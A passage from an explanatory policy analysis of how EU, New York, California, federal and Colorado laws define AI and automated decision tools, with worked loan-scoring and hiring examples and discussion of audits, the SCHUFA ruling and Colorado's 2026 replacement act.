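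The predictor that returns the average raises the opposite problem, because it does learn from data. Suppose last week's temperatures were 18, 20, 19, 21, 22, 20 and 20 degrees. Their mean is 20, so the program predicts 20 for tomorrow. The mean is the single number *c* that minimizes the sum of the squared errors, Σ(*yᵢ* − *c*)². Linear regression does the same with a sloping line instead of one number. Logistic regression fits a curve that estimates a probability, and a neural network chains many such steps together. All these methods fit numbers to data, and there is no obvious mathematical point at which fitting becomes inference.

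The Commission drew a line anyway, based on how well a system performs. It excludes systems whose "performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. Read literally, this test would exclude a large neural network that forecasts a store's sales no better than the average does. It might also exclude a hiring program that ranks candidates no better than chance, even though such a program could treat people worse than an accurate one. The Commission probably did not intend this, since its examples are simple averages and similar baselines. But to apply the test as written, a developer would first have to measure how well the system works.

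### The dispute over logistic regression

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. It multiplies each fact about the borrower by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. A computer calculates the weights that best fit past cases. This is supervised learning, which the Commission lists as a kind of machine learning.

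But paragraph 42 of the guidelines seems to exclude it. The paragraph covers systems used to improve mathematical optimization or to speed up and approximate well-established optimization methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean either that regression itself is outside the definition or that only tools that help such methods run faster are. The Commission adds that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, which favors the first reading. It also suggests that a system may count as basic data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years", a description that fits logistic regression well.

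The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, objected the day after the guidelines first appeared. It argued for the second reading in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). Paragraph 45 distinguishes between "optimising the functioning of the systems" and "adjustments of their decision making models", and excludes only the first. A regression that decides who gets public benefits would involve such adjustments, so ICCL concluded that it is an AI system.

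ICCL also argued that the guidelines contradict recital 12. Under the recital, a capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modeling, and ICCL argued that any one of the three is enough. The Commission accepted that the excluded models infer but denied that they go beyond basic data processing. ICCL called the Commission's reasoning "bizarre" because, it said, the age of a technique should be irrelevant. It also objected to the performance test in paragraph 49. The Commission kept the disputed passages when it adopted the guidelines in July.

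The Commission has a reasonable defense against the charge of contradiction. Recital 12 requires the definition to leave out "simpler traditional software systems". If everything that fits a number to data were AI, the definition would again cover Glauner's program that computes a mean, which the Council had tried to prevent. Statistics has no clear line between AI and simpler software, so someone had to draw one, and the Commission warned against applying the definition mechanically.

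It also pointed out that the Act imposes no duties on the vast majority of AI systems. Lawyers from Linklaters, writing in Conventus Law, similarly argued that the technology needed for regulated uses is often sophisticated enough to be clearly AI, and that for other uses, whether a system counts as AI is "largely academic". This argument is persuasive for weather models and chess programs, but much weaker for credit and public benefits, which are regulated uses where a simple formula can be enough.

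The argument from age is the Commission's weakest. Long use may mean that people understand how a method fails, but it does not make a biased set of weights fair. Banks have used neural networks to read checks since the 1990s, and few people would exclude those networks from the definition of AI. If the Commission wanted to protect existing products from sudden new duties, the Act already has a transitional rule for that. Companies can keep supplying high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, as long as the design does not change significantly. A regulation of July 2026 postponed those duties, and according to the European Parliament they apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that one unit lawfully on the market before the relevant date is enough to protect later units of the same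 model.

For systems that make decisions about people, ICCL's reading is better. The disputed paragraph appears under a heading about improving optimization, and logistic regression is a model that developers fit using an optimization method, not an optimization method itself. But only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding answer, and the first cases under the Act may not give it the chance. In one, a Bulgarian telecom company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees falls under the Act's right to an explanation, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). If the billing program only applies a price list, it follows rules that people wrote and should be outside the definition. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*,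 argued in May that neither this case nor a second one could succeed under that right yet.

### Three scorers and one applicant

A hypothetical loan application shows why the answer matters. The applicant has missed two payments in the last two years, moved during that time, and owes 45 percent of her yearly income. Three banks score her automatically, and all three refuse her.

The first bank uses a points table that a credit officer wrote from experience. It adds 10 points for each missed payment, 5 for a recent move and 1 for every 5 percent of income owed, and the bank refuses anyone above 25. The applicant has 20 + 5 + 9 = 34 points.

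The second bank fitted a logistic regression to its past loans. With *m* for missed payments, *a* equal to 1 after a recent move and 0 otherwise, and *d* for debt as a share of income, its formula is:

*z* = −4 + 0.9*m* + 0.5*a* + 2*d*

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

For this applicant *z* is −4 + 1.8 + 0.5 + 0.9 = −0.8, which gives a probability of about 31 percent. The bank refuses anyone above 20 percent.

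The third bank uses boosted decision trees. A computer built several hundred small trees of yes-or-no questions from past loans, each correcting the earlier trees' errors. Together they put her risk at 28 percent, and this bank's limit is also 20 percent.

| Scorer | Source of the rule | Result and limit | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points table | A credit officer's judgment | 34 points, limit 25 | Probably not, because a person set every rule |
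| Logistic regression | Weights fitted to past loans | 31%, limit 20% | Disputed |
| Boosted trees | Trees fitted to past loans | 28%, limit 20% | Yes |

The AI Act treats judging people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and all three banks do this. They differ only in whether their systems meet the Act's definition of AI, so the second bank has any of the heavier duties only if that definition is read broadly.

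The first two scorers are more alike than they look. Multiplying the second bank's weights by ten gives 9 points for a missed payment, 5 for a recent move and 1 for every 5 percent of income owed, with a limit of about 26. The applicant would have 32 points. If the credit officer had chosen 9 points for a missed payment and a limit of 26, instead of 10 and 25, the two banks would refuse almost exactly the same people. On ICCL's reading, only one of them would have an AI system, because of where the numbers came from.

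Whether that difference tracks risk depends on which risk the law is meant to address. It does not track the risk of unfair refusal, because all three scorers can penalize people who have just moved, which may hurt immigrants and young people. The regression and the trees may have learned this pattern from past biased lending. The officer may have been prejudiced, and nobody has tested the officer's table against data. A law meant to prevent unfair refusals is therefore underbroad if it leaves the table out.

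Technique matters more if the risk is that nobody can explain a refusal. The first bank can tell the applicant that she lost 20 of her 34 points for missed payments, and the second can give nearly the same answer. The third cannot do this as easily, because the effect of a missed payment depends on her other answers across hundreds of trees. A definition aimed at this risk should therefore separate the regression from the trees, as the literal reading of paragraph 42 does. ICCL's reading fits better if the worry is about rules that a computer drew from past data and no person chose.

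Any definition based on technique also gives banks a way around the law. The second bank could have a credit officer copy its regression weights into a points table. Since the Commission looks at how developers built a system as well as how it works in use, the table should still count as the product of a regression. But an inspector who saw only the table could not tell that the numbers came from one.

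## When does a tool count as making an automated decision?

New York City's first law on algorithms, passed in December 2017, covered "computerized implementations of algorithms", whether or not they counted as AI, as long as people used them "to make or assist in making decisions". A definition like this relies on a verb to connect the tool to the decision, and "assist" turned out to cover almost any office software. Later laws used narrower verbs, which exclude more of the harmless tools but also let companies avoid the law by changing how their staff use the software.

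### The spreadsheet argument in New York

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the city council's technology committee, introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of software they used to target services, impose penalties or guide policing. City officials objected that this might be infeasible, create security risks and let people game the systems. According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a history by a coalition of advocates and researchers, the council dropped the disclosure requirement and voted 47–0 for a task force to recommend rules instead.

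The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force began work in the summer of 2018 and spent the following fall and winter mainly debating what an "automated decision system" was. In one hearing, a city agency argued that the definition might include simple spreadsheet formulas, according to *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022). The task force wrote in its final report (2019) that an employee who types figures into a spreadsheet, adds them up and looks at the total "might conceivably" be using such a system, as might someone who searches the internet. It also found "decision" hard to define, since agencies decide everything from which supplies to buy to citywide policy.

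Some members worried that such a broad definition would divert attention from the tools the law was meant for and make any recommendations unworkable. Others wanted to keep it. Meredith Whittaker, a member and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, argued that a system's purpose should determine whether it counts, and that even a spreadsheet could qualify. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* illustrated this with an Excel formula that weights the factors deciding who gets a government benefit. O'Shaughnessy cited a real case from 2020, when British regulators used decades-old statistical methods to calculate students' grades after exams were canceled because of the pandemic. Students and parents protested, and senior officials resigned.

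Both groups had a point, because they were thinking of different spreadsheets. A formula that totals an order for printer paper can be as simple as one that determines a family's benefits, and both assist in a decision. They differ only in how important the decision is, which the definition did not mention.

The task force never agreed on another definition. It recommended ranking each system by features such as whether it aids a decision or only explores data, and how large and lasting its effects on people could be. This would keep the definition broad but limit which systems trigger the law's requirements. The task force left the details to a future city office.

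A lack of real examples also hindered the task force. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019), two members complained that after almost a year the city had not identified "even a single system" for them to study. The task force eventually reviewed four. Without examples, members had to argue about hypothetical spreadsheets and could not check how many real tools a narrower definition would exclude. City agencies now document their algorithmic tools every year, but the city still relies on them to self-report, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

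### Four verbs and three tools

A hypothetical employer with 400 applicants for one job shows how much depends on the verb. It could use any of three tools:

- **Spreadsheet formula:** it adds up the marks that three interviewers gave each applicant, and a manager looks at the totals before choosing.
- **Résumé ranker:** software trained on past hires orders the applicants by predicted fit. A recruiter considers the order together with other information and decides whom to interview.
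- **Automatic refusal:** software scores each application and sends a rejection to everyone below a cutoff, without anyone looking.

The table leaves aside any requirement that the tool use AI and considers only the verb.

| Verb | Spreadsheet formula | Résumé ranker | Automatic refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Facilitate" a decision | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| "Assist" in a decision | Covered | Covered | Covered |
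| "Substantially assist or replace" | Probably not covered | Depends on the weight the recruiter gives it | Covered |
| Decide "solely" by automated means | Not covered | Not covered if the recruiter really decides | Covered |

"Facilitate" is slightly broader than "assist" because it could include a program that only converts résumés into a readable format. Colorado's "substantial factor" standard and its later "materially influence" standard fall roughly between the second and third rows.

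Every wording covers the automatic refusal, and the two narrower ones leave out the formula. The ranker is the hard case. It can repeat past bias across hundreds of applications, yet whether the narrower verbs cover it depends on how the ranking affects the recruiter's thinking. The same software can also move from one column to another. If the employer sets the spreadsheet to reject anyone whose total is below 20 without a manager's review, the formula becomes an automatic refusal.

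### New York's narrower law on hiring

In late 2021 the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which applies to private employers and has been enforced since July 2023. An employer that screens job candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test the tool each year for differences by race and sex, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The law defines the tool as software that uses "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" to produce a simple result, such as a score, classification or recommendation. The software counts only if the employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

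The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces the law, limited that last phrase to three situations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*:

- The employer relies solely on the tool's output.
- The employer uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that came from other factors, including a person's judgment.

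The rule describes the technology much more broadly, so most of the limit on its scope comes from the verb. A tool meets this description if a computer helps choose the inputs or their weights to make a prediction more accurate, so logistic regression qualifies. The department broadened the description in the final version of the rule.

The law also excludes spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters, but this exclusion has little effect because it covers only tools that neither "support" a decision nor materially affect people. A spreadsheet that adds up interview marks does support a decision, so the exclusion does not cover it. The law still does not apply to the spreadsheet, because a person chose what to add up and the computer did not set any weights.

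To test the second situation in the rule, suppose an employer decides whom to interview using a résumé ranker, a work test and a recruiter's rating, each scored out of 100. It invites everyone with a weighted average of at least 70. One applicant gets 30 from the ranker, 80 on the test and 80 from the recruiter.

| Weights (ranker, test, recruiter) | Applicant's average | Result | Audit required? |
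|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 12 + 24 + 24 = 60 | No interview | Yes |
| One third each | 190 ÷ 3 = 63.3 | No interview | Probably not |
| Ranker not used | 160 ÷ 2 = 80 | Interview | No |

She loses the interview because of the ranker in both of the first two cases. But when the weights are equal, no criterion counts more than another, so the employer probably has no duty to audit the tool. One could argue that it does, because the low score overruled two favorable results, which is the third situation. The employer can still change the weights slightly, with little effect on who gets an interview, and claim to be outside the law.

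Gibson Dunn (2023), a law firm, observed that, outside the three situations, the rule appears to let employers use a tool without an audit. Fisher Phillips, which advises employers, called this a loophole that employers can use by making sure that human managers play the predominant role, and reported that bills in the state legislature would close the loophole. However, an employer cannot avoid the audit just because a person makes the final hiring decision, since the department's example requires one for a tool that only screens résumés at an early stage.

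### What employers did

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each, in October and November 2023. Of these employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 with job openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

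These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have used one but decided it fell outside the definition. Others may have put the report where the students could not find it or sent notices only to people who applied. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, who tend to work in professional jobs.

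The researchers asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Another employer in the study published an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Several companies told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt an employer, because the second and third situations also count.

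Employers have a reason to avoid being covered by Local Law 144, because publishing a low impact ratio could invite a lawsuit. Auditors calculate this ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, though this is a rule of thumb and Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But audit providers interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and several providers had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

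A longer search found more audits but left the same uncertainty. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published by early November 2024. Those audits covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, while an industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all tracking software ranks or scores people, and some of these companies may not hire in New York City, so the gap between the two figures overstates how many more companies should have published one.

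A state comptroller's audit of December 2025 called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. Enforcement depended on complaints, but the city's hotline misrouted 75 percent of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. A better definition would not fix weak enforcement, but a poor definition and weak enforcement make each other worse. An applicant who receives no notice does not know that a tool scored her, so she is unlikely to complain.

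The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These could also help determine whether the law covers a tool, because an inspector cannot learn from a company's website how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

The law also affected some employers that might have had little to fear from an audit. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using automated tools altogether, even without enforcement. This helped applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the tools were fairer, and the law does not require audits of recruiters.

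### When a credit score is a decision

The narrowest wording is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are required by a contract, authorized by law or explicitly agreed to by the person. Even then, safeguards apply, usually including the right to have a person review the decision.

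Article 22 does not mention AI, so it avoids the dispute over logistic regression. It covers a bank that automatically refuses loans using a credit officer's points table just as it covers one that uses a neural network. But the word "solely" seems to let a bank easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. A lender had received SCHUFA's score for a person known in court papers as OQ and then refused OQ a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA cited trade secrets and gave only a general explanation. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

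Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, divided Article 22 into three conditions. There must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA plainly produced its scores automatically, and refusing credit is the kind of outcome Article 22 covers, so the difficult question was whether a score counts as a decision.

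In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the law firm TLT, the Court relied on the German court's account that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court also reasoned that treating only the lender as the decision-maker would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not owe OQ the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions, and the lender often could not provide it without knowing how SCHUFA calculated the score.

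The Court kept the "solely" requirement but placed the decision earlier in the process. An employee who routinely follows the score no longer takes the case out of Article 22, because the computer has already made the relevant decision. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, notes that the ruling extends Article 22 to companies that provide scores, and that the Court read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

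The same reasoning seems to cover a résumé ranker if recruiters almost always interview the top 20 names and ignore the rest. The ruling therefore reduces the underbreadth caused by "solely" without covering the spreadsheet that adds up interview marks.

The European test makes it harder to know in advance whether a score counts as a decision. A SCHUFA score may count as a decision when it goes to one bank but only as information when it goes to another that gives it little weight. SCHUFA may not know how its customers use the score, and the Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. New York's rule has the same difficulty, since two employers can use identical software and only one of them may need an audit. But the European test is easier to check, because a regulator with access to the records can count how often low scores led to refusals, while a New York inspector has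 to find out how an employer weighted its criteria.

Article 22 can also apply when little money is involved. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, although CK's credit score was good. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people in CK's position are entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result.

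### California's changing definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency spent several years writing regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and during that time it replaced a broad verb in the definition with a narrower one. Its November 2023 draft covered software that makes or executes a decision, or that helps to "facilitate human decisionmaking". That wording would have included a spreadsheet formula whenever it processed personal information, although the draft's duties applied only to certain uses of ADMT.

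The next drafts changed this to "substantially facilitate", which meant using the output as a "key factor" in a person's decision. The formal proposal of November 2024 excluded calculators, databases and spreadsheets unless they substantially facilitated a decision, and it gave two examples about promotions.

In the first example, a business uses a spreadsheet to run a regression on data about its best managers, then promotes junior employees who have the same characteristics. The proposal counted this as ADMT. In the second, a manager enters the evaluation scores that colleagues gave each junior employee, and the spreadsheet calculates a final score. The proposal did not count this as ADMT, because the software merely organized people's judgments. The examples resolve much of New York's argument by distinguishing between uses of the same program. But they leave a gap, because the weights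 someone gives the evaluations in a formula can also determine who is promoted.

The final regulations are considerably narrower. The agency adopted them in July 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses already using ADMT for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if he or she meets three conditions:

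- The person knows how to interpret and use the output.
- The person reviews the output and any other relevant information.
- The person has the authority to make or change the decision.

Calculators and spreadsheets remain excluded as long as they do not replace human decision-making. The duties include notice and, in many cases, a chance to opt out. They apply to significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care.

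These conditions make the final text stricter than the word "solely" would be on its own. A recruiter who approves every ranking without understanding it would not count as involved, so the employer would have to comply. But the rules don't cover the tool if a trained recruiter reads the résumés and can depart from the ranking, even if the ranking is the most important factor. The 2024 draft would have covered that use, and so would New York's rule.

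Business groups and Governor Gavin Newsom had pressed the agency to narrow the drafts, warning of high costs. Privacy advocates and unions replied that the narrower wording would leave out most of the tools that affect workers and consumers, since companies usually keep a person in the process. People also tend to defer to a computer's score, so a reviewer with full authority to overrule it may rarely do so. The advocates and unions thought the public's main loss was the right to be told when such tools were used. A worker whose manager relied heavily on a score would get no notice of it and could not opt out or ask how the software worked.

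New York's experience supports the concern about notice. Employers there also judge their own reliance on a tool, and researchers could not tell lawful use from violations. California's three conditions give inspectors more specific questions, but the company still holds the information needed to answer them. The older drafts would have reduced this problem without removing it, because a business would still have had to judge whether an output was a "key factor".

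### The proposal to suspend state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium applied to laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Its definition of an automated decision system closely resembled the one in Local Law 144, covering processes derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issue a score, classification or recommendation. Its wording was broader, however, because the output only had to "materially influence or replace" human decision-making.

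A broad definition in a law that regulates software burdens harmless tools, but in the moratorium it would have suspended laws that had little to do with recent AI. For example, states have long reviewed the statistical models that insurers use to set prices. A model that produces a risk score and influences a premium fits the definition of an automated decision system, so a rule written specifically for such models was arguably at risk. The definition of an AI system was also broad because it included any software or hardware that operates "in whole or in part" using AI. Critics, including state attorneys general from both parties, warned that the moratorium could block privacy and consumer protection laws as well as rules on deepfakes.

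The bill's exceptions answered some of this criticism. They spared laws with criminal penalties, and generally applicable laws that treated AI the same as comparable systems. If an employer used a résumé ranker, a state could still have enforced an ordinary ban on hiring discrimination, but not a duty to audit the ranker unless another exception covered it. The hardest cases were laws that mention algorithms or statistical models but were not written to regulate AI.

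The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium from the bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override state laws conflicting with federal policy. It cannot itself repeal a state law, so states can keep enforcing their rules on automated decisions unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

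## Why did Colorado replace its AI law before it took effect?

Colorado had one of the best-known state laws that a federal moratorium could have suspended. In May 2024 it became the first state to pass a broad law on AI in decisions about people, and in May 2026 it replaced the act without ever enforcing it. Critics complained that the act covered too many ordinary tools. The replacement excludes more tools, but its basic definition is wider in one respect, and much of the relief for businesses comes from lighter duties.

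### What the 2024 act covered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) used the OECD's definition of an AI system. Its main duties applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. A decision was consequential if it materially affected whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

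Colorado defined "substantial factor" much more loosely than New York's "substantially assist", though the two phrases sound about equally strict. An AI output qualified if it assisted in making the decision and was "capable of altering" the outcome, whether or not it did. If a recruiter took a program's score into account, the program was high-risk even if she would have made the same choice without it. The FCC's reading of "capacity" had a similar fault.

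The act listed 18 excluded technologies, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers, spreadsheets and anti-fraud software without facial recognition. But a technology lost the exclusion if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A spreadsheet that did neither was already not high-risk, so the list excluded nothing. Two other exclusions had some effect. One covered systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", which the act did not define, and the other covered systems that looked for patterns in past decisions without replacing a person's assessment.

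Within the eight areas, almost any AI tool that helped staff could count as high-risk under the old law, including one that summarized applications, or even a modern spell-checker if a recruiter rejected cover letters for the errors it flagged. According to an article in the National Law Review, employers would "almost certainly" be deployers of high-risk systems, particularly in hiring. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) exaggerated in describing the old approach as treating "every AI-adjacent business tool" as high-risk. A program that forecasts a store's sales, for example, has no part in a decision about anyone's job or loan.

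In December 2024, the software trade group BSA (2024) proposed wording that referred to systems intended to make a consequential decision. Read strictly, this wording would have excluded most résumé rankers, because vendors can describe them as aids for a recruiter who makes the decision.

There were reasons for the broad wording. An unconditional exclusion for spreadsheets would let an employer escape the law by moving its scoring model into Excel. A law meant to prevent discrimination can also properly cover a biased tool that only assists a decision.

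The stronger objection was that every high-risk system carried the same heavy duties, which are reasonable for software that ranks thousands of applicants but hard to justify for a spell-checker. Companies had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful differences in "impact" as well as in treatment. A company using a high-risk system had to run a risk management program, assess the system's impact at least once a year and after any substantial modification, and report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days. Some companies with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessments.

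### From signature to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but urged legislators to change it. He objected in part to judging the results of using AI regardless of intent, a complaint more about the duty the act imposed than about its scope. In August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

In a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, President Trump singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results. In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to challenge the act (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Attorney General Phil Weiser then confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer while the replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*).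 Because only he could enforce the act, this effectively suspended it.

The new law grew out of a proposal by the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026), which changed "AI system" to "automated decision-making technology" and "substantial factor" to "materially influence". FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that a senator introduced the bill on May 1, the Senate passed it on May 7, the House passed it on May 9, and Governor Polis signed it on May 14. xAI's lawsuit added pressure, but by then Polis had been asking for changes for two years.

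The repeal does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so the 2024 act seems to have formally come into force on June 30, 2026. The attorney general had no plans to enforce it during the six months in between.

### The two texts compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* changed every part of the scope clause, and not always in the same direction.

| Part | 2024 act | 2026 act | Effect on scope |
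|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs | Technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person | Wider for simple software, narrower for systems without personal data |
| Link to the decision | Assists and could alter the outcome | Is more than a de minimis factor and affects the outcome | Narrower |
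| Excluded tools | 18 technologies, unless they are a substantial factor | Most of the same technologies without that condition, plus others such as summarizing tools | Narrower |
| Decisions | Eight areas | Seven areas, with limits on work, housing and pricing | Mostly narrower |

The new definition of ADMT does not mention AI or inference. The 2024 act probably did not cover the credit officer's points table in the earlier loan example, but the 2026 act does if the bank runs it on a computer. The change also makes Europe's dispute over logistic regression mostly irrelevant in Colorado.

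*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, asks the attorney general to confirm that the law does not cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, because they "exercise no discretion of their own". But such a tool can apply a bad rule to thousands of people without anyone looking at their cases, and the person who wrote the rule may never learn whom it excluded.

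Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* argued that "materially influence" sets a higher bar than "substantial factor" did. It does, mainly because the AI system's output now has to affect the outcome, whereas before it only had to be capable of doing so.

The law now excludes calculators, databases and spell-checkers whatever their role. It excludes spreadsheets only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning, which leaves some doubt about whether a regression in Excel is excluded. It also excludes advertising, search, routine scheduling and customer service triage. A general-purpose chatbot is excluded if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. An employer that asks such a chatbot to rank applicants probably loses this exclusion, because the employer intends it for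 a consequential decision.

Other changes left the scope alone and lightened the duties. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments among the requirements that Colorado dropped. The duty to report discrimination to the attorney general is also gone. A company that uses a covered tool must still do four things:

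- Notify people before using the tool, for which a prominent public notice is enough.
- Explain the tool's role within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone.
- On request, tell that person how to correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", offer a human review.
- Keep records for three years.

These cuts reduce the burden of the law's remaining overbreadth, but they also make the law less likely to prevent harm. A rejected applicant can learn that a ranking tool played a part, but she cannot tell whether it rejects women more often than men. The 2024 act would have required companies to check for such patterns every year. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, and the new act requires courts to divide fault between a tool's developer and its user. However, someone has to discover the pattern before suing over it.

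Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the new law has no exemption for small organizations and also applies to nonprofits. This matters less than it would have under the old law, because the new law drops the duties from which small companies were exempt.

### Three tools under both laws

| Tool | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé ranker that a recruiter consults | High-risk | Depends on how much the ranking influences the recruiter |
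| Fraud filter that automatically refuses loan applications | High-risk, with a possible defense | Not covered |
| Chatbot that summarizes job applications | High-risk if the recruiter relies on the summaries | Not covered if it only summarizes |

The treatment of the fraud filter changed the most. The 2024 act's exclusion for fraud tools did not cover it because it decided who got a loan. A separate clause provided that the act did not restrict a company's ability to prevent fraud by means other than facial recognition. But the company had to prove that the clause applied, and the clause probably would not have excused a lender from the annual assessment, which seems unlikely to stop it from catching fraud. The 2026 act removes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention" from the definition of a consequential decision, even when the filter refuses the loan by itself.

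If the filter wrongly flags a recent immigrant's short credit history as a sign of a fake identity, the lender does not have to tell her that software refused her or let a person review the refusal. Companies have good reason not to show fraudsters which signals gave them away, but the act already lets companies withhold information that would compromise legally required fraud controls. Legislators could have kept the right to human review.

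The new act doesn't cover the chatbot because it excludes tools that people use "solely" to summarize, organize or present information for human review. The exclusion no longer applies if the chatbot adds that a candidate is a "strong fit", because that is more than summarizing. But a candidate can also miss out on an interview because a summary left out her night-school degree or the reason for a gap in her career. The 2024 act would have covered that summary, since it applied to "any content" about a person that served as a basis for the decision.

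The new law misses several other harms:

- **Health care:** most decisions by hospitals and health insurers are outside the main duties, apart from those about their own employees. Hospitals must give patients a general notice about advanced technologies.
- **Contract work:** the law covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which leaves out independent contractors.
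- **Legal services:** these are no longer on the list of covered areas.
- **Prices:** a higher price counts only if it is reasonably likely to seriously limit or change someone's access to the service.

### How much influence is "material"?

The résumé ranker is the hardest of the three tools because the answer depends on what counts as a de minimis factor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which the attorney general's office issued in August, offered two readings. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, it is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", which may be true when other information played a significantly larger role.

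Standard 2 reuses the phrase "substantial factor" from the repealed 2024 act but gives it a narrower meaning. Under that act, a tool was a substantial factor if it assisted in a decision and could have altered the outcome. Under Standard 2, whether it is one depends on how much weight it has compared with everything else in the decision.

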